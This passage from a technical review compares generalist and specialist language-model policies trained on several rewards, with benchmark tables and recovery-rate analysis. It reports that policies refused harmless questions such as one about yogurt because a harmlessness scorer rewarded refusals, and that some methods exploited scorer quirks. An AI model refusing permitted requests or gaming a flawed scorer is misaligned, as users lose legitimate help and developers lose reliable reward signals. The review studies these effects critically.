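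In the three-answer example, a request for (0.8, 0.8) returns the middle answer every time, whereas the equal-weight optimum chose it only 62% of the time. But a request for (1, 1) matches no answer, so p(s) is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. A trained network will still produce an output, which might be the middle answer, one of the extremes or nonsense. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that such a request requires the policy to extrapolate, and that the training objective doesn't constrain the result.

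A combination of scores that is rare in the data causes a milder form of the same problem. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved an upper bound on the error that is proportional to 1/α, where α is the probability of the requested score in the data. If 1% of answers reach the requested level on each of two independent rewards, only 0.01% reach both, and the bound becomes 100 times looser than for one reward. The part of the bound due to limited data falls only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so making up for the difference could take 100 million times as much data. Practical needs are probably far lower, but the researchers also constructed a simple problem in which the data required grow exponentially with the length of the task.

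*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to several rewards at once. It assumes the requested combination of scores has a positive density in the data, and notes that the formula can be undefined otherwise. Having good examples of each score separately is not enough to satisfy this assumption.

Return-conditioned training also does not reliably combine the good parts of different examples. If one answer has an excellent opening but a poor ending, and another has the reverse, an ideal system would join the two good halves. Brandfonbrener and colleagues present theoretical and experimental evidence that the method cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data.

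Neural networks may still generalise usefully between nearby scores, and the same researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently structured model can learn about high scores from low-scoring examples. Text generation also avoids the problem of luck in their analysis. A bad move in a game of chance sometimes earns a high score, but adding a token to an answer always has the same effect. Coverage is therefore the main concern for language models, and Rewards-in-Context addresses it directly by generating new high-scoring answers.

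### Predictions that experiments can test

Real training departs from these assumptions in several ways. Runs stop before the optimum, scorers have flaws, and test prompts differ from training prompts. Specialists may drift by different amounts, so the geometric mean of their probabilities no longer corresponds to the intended weights. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting how the gap changes with conditions than for predicting its size:

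1. **More training and data for the specialist.** A generalist's advantage on the specialist's own training objective should shrink and eventually disappear. An advantage that persists with ample data and a well-tuned specialist would suggest that the test measures something else.
2. **Larger models.** The gap should shrink when each prompt has its own scorer. When conflicting scorers judge the same answer, part of the gap should remain at any size.
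3. **Smaller datasets.** Positive transfer should be greatest for objectives with few examples and close relatives in the training mixture. Giving the specialist more examples of its own should reduce the generalist's lead.
4. **Order of training.** Training on objectives one after another should cause more damage than mixing them, even when their gradients did not conflict at the end of the first run.
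5. **Distance between specialists.** Merging should lose more as specialists move further apart, and more for opposed rewards than for similar ones. Combining the specialists' predictions should suffer less from distance alone, since it doesn't rely on linearity in the parameters.
6. **Rare score combinations.** Reward-conditioned policies should follow requests that are common in their data and become erratic as the combinations become rarer. Adding examples of a missing combination should help more than adding the same number of ordinary ones.

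## Experiments in which each answer is scored on several qualities

Rewarded Soups (2023) and Rewards-in-Context (2024) were early attempts to match multi-objective RLHF without training a separate policy for each trade-off. Both now serve mainly as baselines. Newer methods usually beat them, but most of the evidence for this comes from the newer methods' designers.

### One policy against eleven

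The most direct comparison with separate policies dates from October 2026. Lee and colleagues used a method they call MAESTRO to train a single policy that takes the weight of each quality from the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They started from LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, and trained a small adapter on it. Two of their datasets contain questions to an assistant, and they scored the answers for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, in pairs and all three together. The third contains Reddit posts to summarise, and they scored the summaries for quality and faithfulness to the post.

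MAESTRO adjusts the distribution from which it draws training weights, whereas earlier methods of this kind keep it fixed. Lee and colleagues found no fixed distribution that worked everywhere. Of the three they tried, the one that drew mostly near-equal weights gave the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO starts with all weights equally likely. At each step, it tests a few settings of the weights and shifts the distribution towards those where the current policy earns the lowest weighted reward.

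A low reward doesn't always mean that more training would help. In the three-answer example from the theory section, the best policy scores 0.93 when one objective has all the weight but only 0.69 when both count equally. MAESTRO would train more on equal weights even if the policy were already the best possible there. MAESTRO's rule still worked well in these experiments, perhaps because compromises between objectives are also hard to learn.

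The researchers compared MAESTRO with eleven policies, each trained by multi-objective RLHF at one setting of two weights, and with four methods that require less compute. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups in which each specialist trains on an uneven mixture of the rewards instead of a single reward. Rewards-in-Context and Panacea each produce one adjustable model. The table shows results on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly risky requests, averaged over five runs. "Lowest reward" is a method's lowest weighted reward for harmlessness and helpfulness across the eleven settings.

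| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume, harmless and helpful | Hypervolume, humorous and helpful | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven separate policies | 101.94 | Plotted only | Plotted only | Not given |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.32 |
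| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO beats the four methods that need less compute in every column. With three objectives, it also covers a wider region than the two merging methods and Rewards-in-Context. MAESTRO is compared with the separate policies using plotted fronts, and it matches or exceeds those policies there.

MAESTRO saves compute by training one adjustable policy in place of eleven ordinary ones. The eleven runs took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 each, and MAESTRO took 8.95. A developer who wants a single fixed trade-off would therefore save almost no compute.

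On summarisation, the advantage mostly disappears. MAESTRO had a hypervolume of 1.478 and Bone Soups had 1.470, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. MAESTRO came fourth of the five methods on the lowest reward. The two objectives barely conflict, so there is little trade-off between them to cover. When Lee and colleagues used a different summary scorer, MAESTRO gave nearly the same answers at every setting, and even the separate policies differed only slightly. In such cases, a developer gains little from either eleven policies or one adjustable policy.

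### Why the supposed upper bound was not one

Lee and colleagues call the separate policies a "per-preference oracle", meaning the best that any method could do at each setting. But MAESTRO sometimes beat them, so in those cases they weren't optimal for the quantity on the plots. Several details of the experiment help explain why.

Every policy trained for only one pass through the prompts, and the researchers did not report tuning the separate policies individually. They did repeat MAESTRO and Bone Soups at three learning rates, and the fronts of both methods moved, so the separate policies might also have improved at another rate.

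The drift penalty also limited the policies' rewards. MAESTRO's front improved when the researchers weakened the penalty, so higher rewards were possible than the original run achieved. They also raised the limit on total drift in those runs, which makes it hard to say how much each change contributed. The plots leave out the penalty, which favors policies that drift further.

MAESTRO also had help from its prompt, which describes each objective as well as giving the weights. The description of humour tells the model to "keep it brief and casual", which is close to a hint about what earns a high humour score. The separate policies, as the researchers define them, receive only the user's request, so they had to learn this through trial and error. Removing the descriptions made MAESTRO's fronts worse, especially for humour and helpfulness.

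A more encouraging possibility is that the adjustable policy learns each setting from its neighbours, since training at weights of 0.6 and 0.4 probably teaches it something about 0.5 and 0.5. The experiment can't separate this from the other explanations. That would require giving the separate policies the same descriptions, tuning them, and training them until their rewards stopped rising.

The result is still useful to a developer with about nine GPU hours per run, because one adjustable policy did as well as eleven fixed ones. It gives much less information about how far that policy falls short of the best possible one.

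### Changing the scorer or the objective

When Lee and colleagues rescored finished answers with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead and only Rewards-in-Context did badly. On both assistant datasets, the Pareto front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning.

If a reward model gives high scores to a certain phrase, Rewards-in-Context learns to use the phrase whenever the prompt specifies a high score. Reinforcement learning can exploit the same flaw, but it did so less in this experiment.

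The rescoring also showed that the harmlessness scorer favored refusals, even in response to a question about yogurt, and that this affected every method on the HH-RLHF dataset. The scorer was trained on comparisons between more and less harmful answers. A refusal is often the better answer to a dangerous request, and the scorer seems to have learned to favor refusals in general. When nearly all of a policy's weight is on harmlessness, an answer about calcium and protein has no advantage over a refusal.

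A harmlessness specialist trained on this scorer would refuse the yogurt question and earn a high reward. A generalist that answered it would earn less, even though most users would prefer the generalist. Part of any gap between the two models measured with such a scorer may therefore come from the generalist giving better answers.

Not every request in BeaverTails seems harmful, although Lee and colleagues consider it the cleaner test because they regard its requests as truly harmful and refusal as the right response. One request asks which animals a person can hunt for fun, and a policy with all its weight on harmlessness refused it. Hunting is legal in many places, so this refusal looks rather like the yogurt one.

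Lee and colleagues also moved policies to a new pair of objectives by changing only the prompt. This worked when humour replaced harmlessness and vice versa, and each time the policy traced most of a Pareto front. They conclude that the policy learned to follow a stated preference. This is plausible, but helpfulness stayed in both pairs, and the prompt described the new objective in words. A harder test would use two new objectives, at least one of which is difficult to describe.

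### Specialised heads on mathematics, values and tutoring

In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a policy with a separate output head for each objective. Each preference pair updates the shared part of the model and the head for its objective. At test time, a user can choose one head or average the raw output scores of several. The full system, called MAHALO, can also use reward models to guide generation.

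The experiments covered three areas. In mathematics, the objectives were correct answers and engaging explanations. For human values, they were helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. In tutoring, which used conversations about Python programming, they were accuracy and engagement. The starting models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for mathematics and tutoring, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for human values. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over three runs.

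| Method | Maths: correct | Maths: engaging | Helpful | Honest | Truthful | Tutoring: accurate | Tutoring: engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1 | 50.1 | 58.0 | 30.4 | 18.9 | 65.6 | 32.2 |
| DPO on all pairs, one head | 72.5 | 71.6 | 60.4 | 30.6 | 20.1 | 70.4 | 44.6 |
| MODPO | 72.8 | 73.7 | 61.8 | 34.8 | 23.3 | 70.5 | 36.0 |
| Merged specialists | 72.6 | 73.5 | 61.3 | 32.2 | 21.5 | Not tested | Not tested |
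| Head for that objective | 73.5 | 88.4 | 63.1 | 35.2 | 22.9 | 70.1 | 44.8 |
| All heads, averaged | 72.5 | 87.3 | 63.9 | 36.9 | 24.8 | 68.9 | 45.1 |

None of these rows gives scores for a specialist model. The one-head baseline pools the preference pairs from all the objectives, although Shen and colleagues describe it as training for a single objective. They trained separate specialists to make the merged model, but they report only the merged model's scores. Their experiment therefore compares several ways to make a generalist and doesn't measure the gap between generalists and specialists.

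The heads specialised surprisingly little. In mathematics, the accuracy head scored 86.7 for engagement, almost as high as the engagement head, although none of the engagement pairs had updated it directly. Most of the improvement must have come through the shared part of the model. For human values, averaging the heads gave a better result on each value than using the head trained for it. The three values are positively correlated in this dataset (0.49 to 0.74), so each head probably contributes useful information about the other values. In tutoring, the heads had no clear advantage over ordinary DPO on pooled data.

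The large gain in engagement also calls for caution. All the judges rated the trained model as more engaging, but they differed a good deal on how much. A Qwen model judged which explanations were engaging, both when the researchers built the training pairs and when they tested the result. In a check on 100 problems, it rated 46% of the starting model's answers and 85% of the trained model's as engaging, a gain of 39 points. By majority vote, three human annotators rated 64% and 87% as engaging, a gain of 23 points. GPT-4o, judging a larger set, found a gain of 12.6 points. Shen and colleagues write that GPT-4o's results closely match the original judge's in scale, but its gain was only about a third as large.

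Pooling preference pairs can badly damage a model when the objectives conflict. The researchers built a set of 7,500 pairs in which the more helpful answer was the less honest one. Ordinary DPO, with one head for both kinds of judgement, scored 34.0 for helpfulness and 7.3 for honesty, far below the starting model. The averaged heads scored 61.2 and 35.3. Merged specialists did about as well, with 60.7 and 35.0, as did MODPO, with 61.3 and 33.9. All three methods kept track of which objective each judgement referred to, and all three avoided most of the damage.

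Scalarised reinforcement learning was less reliable. When the researchers trained a model with equal weights on the three normalised rewards, its helpfulness rose to 67.6, the highest of any trained model without guidance, but its honesty fell to 29.2 and its truthfulness to 14.6, both below the starting model's scores. Training favoured helpfulness despite the equal weights, presumably because helpfulness was easier to raise.

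The researchers also tested the starting mathematics model without training it further. It wrote five candidates for each step, and a reward model picked the best. This reached 79.9% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for the best trained head. Because every trained model fell so far short of the accuracy that was possible, a small difference between them is weak evidence that sharing a model doesn't reduce accuracy.

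### Building on existing specialists

Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, started with models that had each been trained on a single objective. Their system, HoE, compresses each specialist's parameter changes into an adapter and merges specialists to make more adapters for particular trade-offs. It then trains small routers to choose among the adapters as the model reads the input. When the objectives are given new weights, HoE mixes the components whose weights are closest.

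Li and colleagues tested HoE on 14 objectives, mostly with Llama-2-7B. In two-objective tests, it came close to separately trained policies, which they call the theoretical upper bound, and it always beat Rewarded Soups. In the MAESTRO result, by contrast, the generalist sometimes outperformed the separate policies. Both results are compatible with the theory, since how close a generalist comes depends on how well the separate policies were trained. Li and colleagues also trained separate policies for only a few settings, because each one takes a lot of compute, so they estimated much of the upper bound by interpolating between those settings.

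The five-objective test scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With equal weights, HoE averaged 62.1, Rewards-in-Context 61.1, multi-objective decoding 60.0 and Rewarded Soups 58.2. When the researchers moved most of the weight to complexity and verbosity, HoE's scores changed less than those of Rewards-in-Context. HoE gained 1.8 points in verbosity, while Rewards-in-Context gained 6.1 but lost 8.3 in correctness. HoE still had the higher weighted total, about 54.5 to 53.4, but a user who wanted a pronounced change of style might prefer Rewards-in-Context.

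The two older methods rank differently across these studies. Rewards-in-Context beat Rewarded Soups on the five objectives here and on hypervolume in the summarisation test of Lee and colleagues, but it lost clearly on both BeaverTails pairs. A single benchmark would therefore tell a developer little about which to choose.

HoE did best when one objective had all the weight. On prompts that no method had trained on, it scored 3.05 for helpfulness when asked only for helpfulness, while PAD, which steers a model's choice of tokens as it writes, scored 1.41. When the request was for both helpfulness and harmlessness, PAD scored higher, at 1.25 to HoE's 1.02. With a single objective, HoE is nearly the original specialist, so its strongest results show that it preserves specialists well but are weaker evidence about how it handles compromises between objectives.

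A side experiment measures the gap directly, which is rare, though its objectives apply to different prompts. A mathematics specialist solved 70.6% of a set of school-level problems, and the starting model solved 26.2%. A single adapter merged from specialists in mathematics, code and Chinese solved 50.4%, about 20 points less than the mathematics specialist, for a recovery rate of 55%. The full HoE system has more adapters and might do better.

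HoE's reported computing requirements are low. For three objectives, it trains 8 million parameters, stores 7.64 billion in total and takes about 1.23 times as long as a single model to answer, compared with about 3.1 times for multi-objective decoding. These figures exclude the training of the specialists, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. They also chose a scaling factor for the compressed mathematics specialist using test results, and decided which routers to add after seeing evaluation results. Some of HoE's lead may therefore come from tuning to the test.

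### Specialists with a strict order of priority

When scores are combined in a weighted sum, an answer can make up for being wrong by being short. To prevent this, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, ranked their objectives so that a lower one matters only after the higher ones are satisfied. They worked with a Cohere model that has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token, and tested it on three mathematics competitions with 50 answers per problem.

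In this method, the student writes an answer, and the training code checks it against the objectives in order of priority. The specialist for the first objective the answer fails becomes the teacher. If a lower-priority teacher would change a token's probabilities in a way that conflicts with a higher-priority specialist, the method removes the conflicting part of the change. An answer that passes every check produces almost no update.

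Jang and colleagues trained seven candidate specialists for 300 steps each. One learned only from whether the final answer was correct. Four each learned from a judge's ratings of a different aspect of the reasoning, one from the average of those ratings, and one from a score for brevity that counted only when the answer was correct. The specialists trained on overall reasoning quality and on the validity of the steps were better teachers of correctness than the one trained on correctness alone. The researchers think the judge's ratings gave more detailed feedback. They dropped the specialist for clear writing because its writing was no clearer than the starting model's.

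A comparison with the correctness-only specialist would therefore have made the generalist look better than it should, so the researchers compared it with the stronger specialist instead. The table shows their simpler setting, in which one specialist teaches both correctness and reasoning quality and another teaches conciseness. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | Correct answers | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
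|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1 | 71.9 | 78.5 |
| Reasoning specialist | 74.4 | 77.0 | 79.6 |
| Conciseness specialist | 71.1 | 70.8 | 81.3 |
| Rewarded Soups, 2:1 for reasoning | 73.5 | 76.2 | 79.7 |
| One run on all rewards | 73.4 | 73.9 | 79.9 |
| Combined by distillation | 74.5 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Jang and colleagues report that the combined model recovered 102.9% of the gain in correctness, 103.3% of the gain in reasoning quality and 46.9% of the gain in conciseness. However, the combined model differed little from the reasoning specialist, which already had 39.2% of the gain in conciseness. Their scores were within 0.2 points of each other on every measure.

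The training record suggests why. A higher-priority specialist can restrict an update only when a lower-priority one is teaching, and this happened for 0.6% of the answers, so the conciseness specialist was apparently almost never the teacher. In this setting the method mostly copied the reasoning specialist. That is reasonable given the stated priorities, but it provides little evidence about how well the method merges two abilities.

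With four specialists and five objectives, the combined model, produced by distillation, recovered 90.6% of the gain in correctness and 88.6% of the gain in valid reasoning. A single training run on all the rewards, which gave no credit for wrong answers, recovered 57.1% and 55.7%. The combined model did slightly worse than the starting model at checking its work and avoiding wasted steps. Its average recovery rate was 39.6%, while the specialist for valid reasoning, used alone, averaged 42.4%. That specialist also scored higher on the first three objectives in the priority order, so a developer who followed that order strictly would deploy it instead of the combined model.

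The recovery rates also depend on which specialist is used as the reference. The specialist for checking work scored higher on valid reasoning than the specialist for valid reasoning, 82.6 to 81.2. Measured against the higher score, the combined model's recovery on that objective falls from 88.6% to about 71%. The model made from four specialists was slightly more concise than the one made from two, but its recovery rate for conciseness was lower, 28.0% instead of 46.9%, because the four included a specialist that wrote even shorter answers.

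In one run, the researchers trained a model on correctness, reasoning quality and brevity at once, giving them equal weights and normalising each reward separately with GDPO. The average answer shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. Raising the weight on correctness to 25 brought accuracy back to 70.0%. This run rewarded short answers even when they were wrong, which the conciseness specialist's training did not, so the run in the table is the fairer comparison.

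Even that comparison gave the specialists more compute. The joint run had 300 training steps, while the specialist route had 300 for each of seven candidates, followed by 40 or 80 steps of distillation. Chance matters too, because the best specialist gained only 3.3 points of accuracy in the simpler setting. Three repetitions of the two-specialist distillation recovered 89%, 103% and 120% of that gain, although their accuracies were within about one point of each other.

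### What older models and learned scorers can show

Lee and colleagues and Li and colleagues both mainly used Llama-2-7B, with the same reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The helpfulness and harmlessness reward models are built on GPT-2 large, which dates from 2019. Because a quirk in a shared reward model would affect both studies, their agreement on these objectives is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent studies.

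The humour scorer is a classifier that separates humorous from ordinary text, and Lee and colleagues note that it gives higher scores to brief, casual replies than to long explanations. The helpfulness model gives higher scores to thorough replies, so some of the measured conflict between humour and helpfulness comes from answer length. People can be funny at length, and measurements with a better humour scorer might show a much milder trade-off.

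The base model can also determine which method looks good. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO, an earlier method that writes the weights in the prompt, and got nearly the same trade-off at every setting. Gupta and colleagues had obtained a wide range of trade-offs with a larger model, longer training and updates to all the parameters. Lee and colleagues sensibly attribute the failure to their own setup, but their successes may depend on that setup too.

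The comparison with prompting is probably the most outdated. The Llama-2 starting model's answers hardly changed when a prompt asked for 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, so almost any training for adjustability looked valuable. Current models follow written instructions far better. Simply asking for a careful or playful answer might now produce much of the range that MAESTRO had to learn, but none of these experiments tests that.

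These studies give better evidence of what can happen than of how large an effect to expect. They show that one small model can cover a wide range of trade-offs between qualities, and that a policy can earn high rewards by refusing harmless questions. Using a larger model doesn't remove the second problem, because a more capable policy may be better at finding answers that a flawed scorer overrates. A developer who wants to measure the gap between a current model and specialists would need to train the specialists from that model and score both with judges that neither was trained on.

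## Experiments in which each domain has its own reward

When each prompt has its own scorer, the objectives don't force a compromise, and a large enough model could in theory match every specialist. Four studies published in 2026 compared one model with specialists in domains such as mathematics, coding and tool use. Three tested joint training, which mixes prompts from every domain in a single run. In two of these, it came within two points of the specialists on average or slightly beat them, and in the third it fell behind. The fourth study produced a generalist that beat all four of its specialists. Every comparison used Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so differences in model family can't explain the different results.

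### Five domains and one starting model

*To Mix or To Merge* first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14 million example answers. Without this step, the model could barely write well-formed code or valid tool calls, so it would rarely have earned a reward. The paper then trained five specialists from the fine-tuned model with GRPO, for 400 steps each. The joint model trained for 1,000 steps on the same 87,699 prompts mixed together, and each answer was scored by the checker for its domain. The paper also distilled the five specialists into one model.

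The table compares each domain's specialist with the two generalists. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions from many disciplines, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly.

| Test | Starting model | Specialist | Joint model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 56.04 | 77.66 | 81.20 | 80.57 |
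| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.30 | 70.42 | 73.39 | 74.48 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.92 | 65.00 | 63.21 | 63.31 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 52.00 | 58.86 | 56.57 | 58.86 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.75 | 6.26 | 7.18 | 7.25 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.68 | 53.79 | 53.62 | 55.18 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 79.48 | 90.94 | 93.53 | 93.90 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 38.44 | 59.52 | 61.22 | 59.18 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.05 | 59.14 | 60.74 | 61.37 |
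| Average | 47.96 | 60.18 | 61.18 | 61.57 |

The recovery rate is 108% for the joint model and 111% for the distilled one. Coding is the only domain where the joint model clearly trails, by about two points on each test. The LiveCodeBench v6 scores come from only one sampled answer per problem, so chance could easily account for the difference there. The v5 result is more reliable because it uses eight samples per problem.

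A recovery rate above 100% means that the specialists had not reached the best possible scores on these tests, but it doesn't show that the joint model is better at everything within a domain. On AIME 2025, the researchers compared it with the mathematics specialist problem by problem, using 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems. To two decimal places, the joint model's success rate was higher on 12 problems, lower on 9 and equal on 9, although the paper's text gives 16, 11 and 3. Its overall lead came from four problems, where its success rate was 21 to 50 percentage points higher. On the other 26, the specialist was ahead by about two points on average. Joint training therefore changed which problems the model could solve reliably, and a different set of 30 problems might have favoured the specialist.

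### What 58.3% of the GPU hours means

The five specialists took 15,779 GPU hours to train, and distilling them took another 1,452. The joint run took 10,051 GPU hours, which is 58.3% of that total. A developer who kept the specialists separate or merged their weights would not need distillation, and the joint run would then take 64% as many GPU hours as the specialists. One such merge, using TIES, averaged 61.00, practically the same as the joint model.

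The joint run used fewer GPU hours in total because it took 1,000 steps, while the specialists took 2,000 between them. Each joint step used about 10 GPU hours, more than the specialists' average of 8. A coding step took about 16 GPU hours and a science or instruction-following step about 3, because answers differ in length and some are slow to check.

In an experiment with similar budgets, a model merged from five specialists, each trained for 200 steps, scored 4.15 points lower than the joint model. The gap was 9.4 points on AIME 2024 and 7.8 on IFBench, but only 0.4 on GPQA-Diamond.

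The joint run and the shortened specialist runs processed the same number of prompts, but the joint run probably used more compute. At their average GPU time per step, the shortened runs would have taken about 7,900 GPU hours, excluding any merging, so the joint run used roughly 27% more. The shortened runs also gave every domain the same number of steps. A developer with a fixed number of GPU hours could stop training on the domains that need little compute when they level off, and use the remaining hours on the others. The result favours joint training when each specialist run must be short, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

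Wu and colleagues reached almost the same ratio by a different calculation. Their joint run at 4 billion parameters took 58% of the hours used to train the specialists. Adding distillation to the specialists' hours, as *To Mix or To Merge* does, would lower the figure to 51%. At 8 billion parameters, the figures are 67% and 56%.

### The same specialists merged and distilled at two sizes

Wu and colleagues used the same five domains but started from models that had already been through their developer's full training. These were Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. The smaller model is a later version and scores higher on most tests. They trained each specialist for 300 steps and the joint model for 800. They then merged the specialists by task arithmetic and, separately, distilled them for 300 steps. The average in the table covers eight tests.

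| Model | 4B: AIME 2025 | 4B: IFBench | 4B: BFCL | 4B: average | 8B: AIME 2025 | 8B: IFBench | 8B: BFCL | 8B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.1 | 30.3 | 63.9 | 57.0 | 19.0 | 25.9 | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Specialists | 52.3 | 49.0 | 72.2 | 63.9 | 39.2 | 42.8 | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| Merged | 54.9 | 41.0 | 71.8 | 63.7 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 53.7 |
| Joint | 53.0 | 39.8 | 71.3 | 62.3 | 45.7 | 37.9 | 65.6 | 54.6 |
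| Distilled | 51.2 | 47.3 | 72.4 | 63.3 | 37.1 | 42.8 | 62.2 | 53.2 |

At 4 billion parameters, the recovery rates are 97% for merging, 92% for distillation and 77% for joint training. At 8 billion they are 99%, 95% and 107%, so joint training moves from last to first.

Most of the joint model's shortfall at the smaller size comes from instruction following. It scored 39.8 on IFBench, compared with 49.0 for the specialist, and gained about half as much from training. It had seen about half as many instruction-following prompts, roughly 19,000 compared with 38,400, because these made up only 19% of the mixture. When Wu and colleagues plotted IFBench scores against the number of such prompts seen, the joint model's curve closely followed the specialist's. The other domains apparently neither helped nor hindered instruction following, and more prompts of this kind would probably have narrowed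 the gap.

The distilled model was trained on even fewer instruction-following prompts, about 15,000, but did much better, keeping 91% of the gain on IFBench. This is probably because the teacher gave feedback on every token. A developer who already has a good instruction-following specialist therefore has reason to distil it, especially if instruction following is a small part of the mixture.

Mathematics shows the opposite pattern at 8 billion parameters. The joint model beat the mathematics specialist by 6.5 points on AIME 2025 and 7.3 on AIME 2026, although it was trained on fewer mathematics prompts (25,800, compared with 38,400). At 4 billion parameters, its lead was less than one point on both tests. Wu and colleagues attribute the larger lead to training on the other domains. That probably explains some of it, since training on science alone raised the 8-billion-parameter model's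 scores on the two tests by 2.2 and 4.5 points.

Training of the mathematics specialist may also have stopped too early. The specialist was still improving when its run ended after 300 updates, while the joint model trained for 800 and was behind the specialist at update 300. Continuing the specialist's run to 800 updates would show how much of the joint model's lead came from the other domains, but the published comparison does not include such a run.

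Qwen3-8B's long-reasoning mode, which strong merging had partly switched back on, may also have influenced the reversal. Measuring how often the joint model used this mode would help explain why the reversal appeared only at this size.

### Which domains help each other

The table shows transfer as the change in score, in points, from the starting model. The benchmarks are AIME 2025 for mathematics, GPQA-Diamond for science, LiveCodeBench v5 for coding, IFBench for instructions and BFCL for tool use.

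| Trained on → tested on | *To Mix or To Merge*, 4B | Wu and colleagues, 4B | Wu and colleagues, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics → science | +15.8 | +4.6 | +6.4 |
| Science → mathematics | +5.1 | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| Mathematics → coding | +3.7 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Coding → mathematics | +3.9 | −1.9 | −0.2 |
| Instructions → mathematics | +9.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Instructions → tool use | +0.5 | −9.8 | −0.9 |
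| Tool use → instructions | +2.4 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Tool use → coding | +7.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Mathematics → tool use | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

In all three settings, training on either mathematics or science improved performance on the other. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the mathematics specialist scored within half a point of the science specialist on GPQA-Diamond at both model sizes. *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that its science tests depend more on reasoning and calculation than on knowledge of science, which would explain why mathematics training helps so much on them.

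The evidence on coding is weaker. In Wu and colleagues' results, coding and mathematics have small and inconsistent effects on each other, although they place coding in a group of reasoning domains that reinforce one another. At 4 billion parameters, coding training lowered the AIME 2025 score by 1.9 points and raised the AIME 2026 score by 3.0. Each test has only 30 problems, so these changes look more like noise around a slight benefit than a dependable effect.

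Instruction-following training badly damaged tool use in one setting and barely affected it in the other two. The large drop is probably not an accident of one run. When Wu and colleagues trained a second instruction-following specialist from the same 4-billion-parameter model, this time as a small adapter, its tool-use score fell by 11.4 points. Tool use seems to have been easier to damage in that starting model than in the others.

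Positive transfer was much larger in *To Mix or To Merge*. Even instruction-following training raised the AIME 2025 score by 9.2 points, whereas Wu and colleagues found that it had no benefit in mathematics. The difference is likely due to the starting models. The model in *To Mix or To Merge* had only learned to imitate example answers, so its first reinforcement learning in any domain may have taught it general habits, such as finishing an answer within the length limit. The other two models had probably learned those habits already. If so, part of the apparent transfer is a benefit of reinforcement learning in general, and a developer starting from a finished model can expect less of it.

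Here too, one-to-one transfer predicted the gap poorly. Instruction-following training harmed tool use at 4 billion parameters, but the joint model scored within a point of the tool-use specialist. Joint training could repair the damage because it kept returning to tool-use prompts. The merged model lost only 0.4 points without further training, evidently because adding the tool-use specialist's changes restored most of what the instruction-following changes had disturbed.

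In *To Mix or To Merge*, merging pairs of specialists often helped one domain more than the other. Merging the mathematics and coding specialists raised the AIME 2024 score from 77.66 to 80.29 but lowered the LiveCodeBench v5 score from 65.00 to 60.42. Merging the coding and tool-use specialists improved both domains, to 66.49 on LiveCodeBench v5 and 62.28 on BFCL. Trial merges take little compute, so a developer could use them to find domains that don't combine well before starting a long joint training run.

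### What the task vectors add

Wu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the specialists' parameters. They measured the cosine similarity between pairs of task vectors, which is 1 when two specialists' changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a middle layer, mathematics and science had a similarity of 0.022 at 4 billion parameters and 0.051 at 8 billion. For mathematics and coding, it was about 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion. Every pair involving instruction following or tool use was within 0.0023 of zero.

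These similarities are all small, but two random directions in a space with tens of millions of dimensions would usually have a similarity of about 0.0001, so the overlap between mathematics and science is real. It also helps explain why the merged model did well in mathematics, since the science and coding updates moved the weights slightly in a direction useful for mathematics. The other updates did not help instruction following in this way, and the merged model kept only about 60% of the instruction-following gain on IFBench.

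The similarity is the same in both directions, like the inner product of two gradients, so it can't explain why instruction-following training hurt tool use far more than tool-use training hurt instruction following. A similarity near zero also doesn't rule out damage.

*To Mix or To Merge* found higher similarity among mathematics, coding and science too. It also reports that specialists changed many of the same parameters, with an overlap of about 0.47 between two specialists, compared with 0.18 for random selections of the same size. This overlap is weaker evidence of shared skills, because a parameter counted as changed if it moved by more than 0.1% of its own value, and parameters that start close to zero would easily meet that threshold in every run.

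### Repeated attempts and untrained abilities

Wu and colleagues think their generalists probably score higher because they solve familiar problems more consistently, rather than because they solve problems that were previously out of reach. They base this on competition mathematics, where the generalists' advantage disappeared with 32 attempts per problem.

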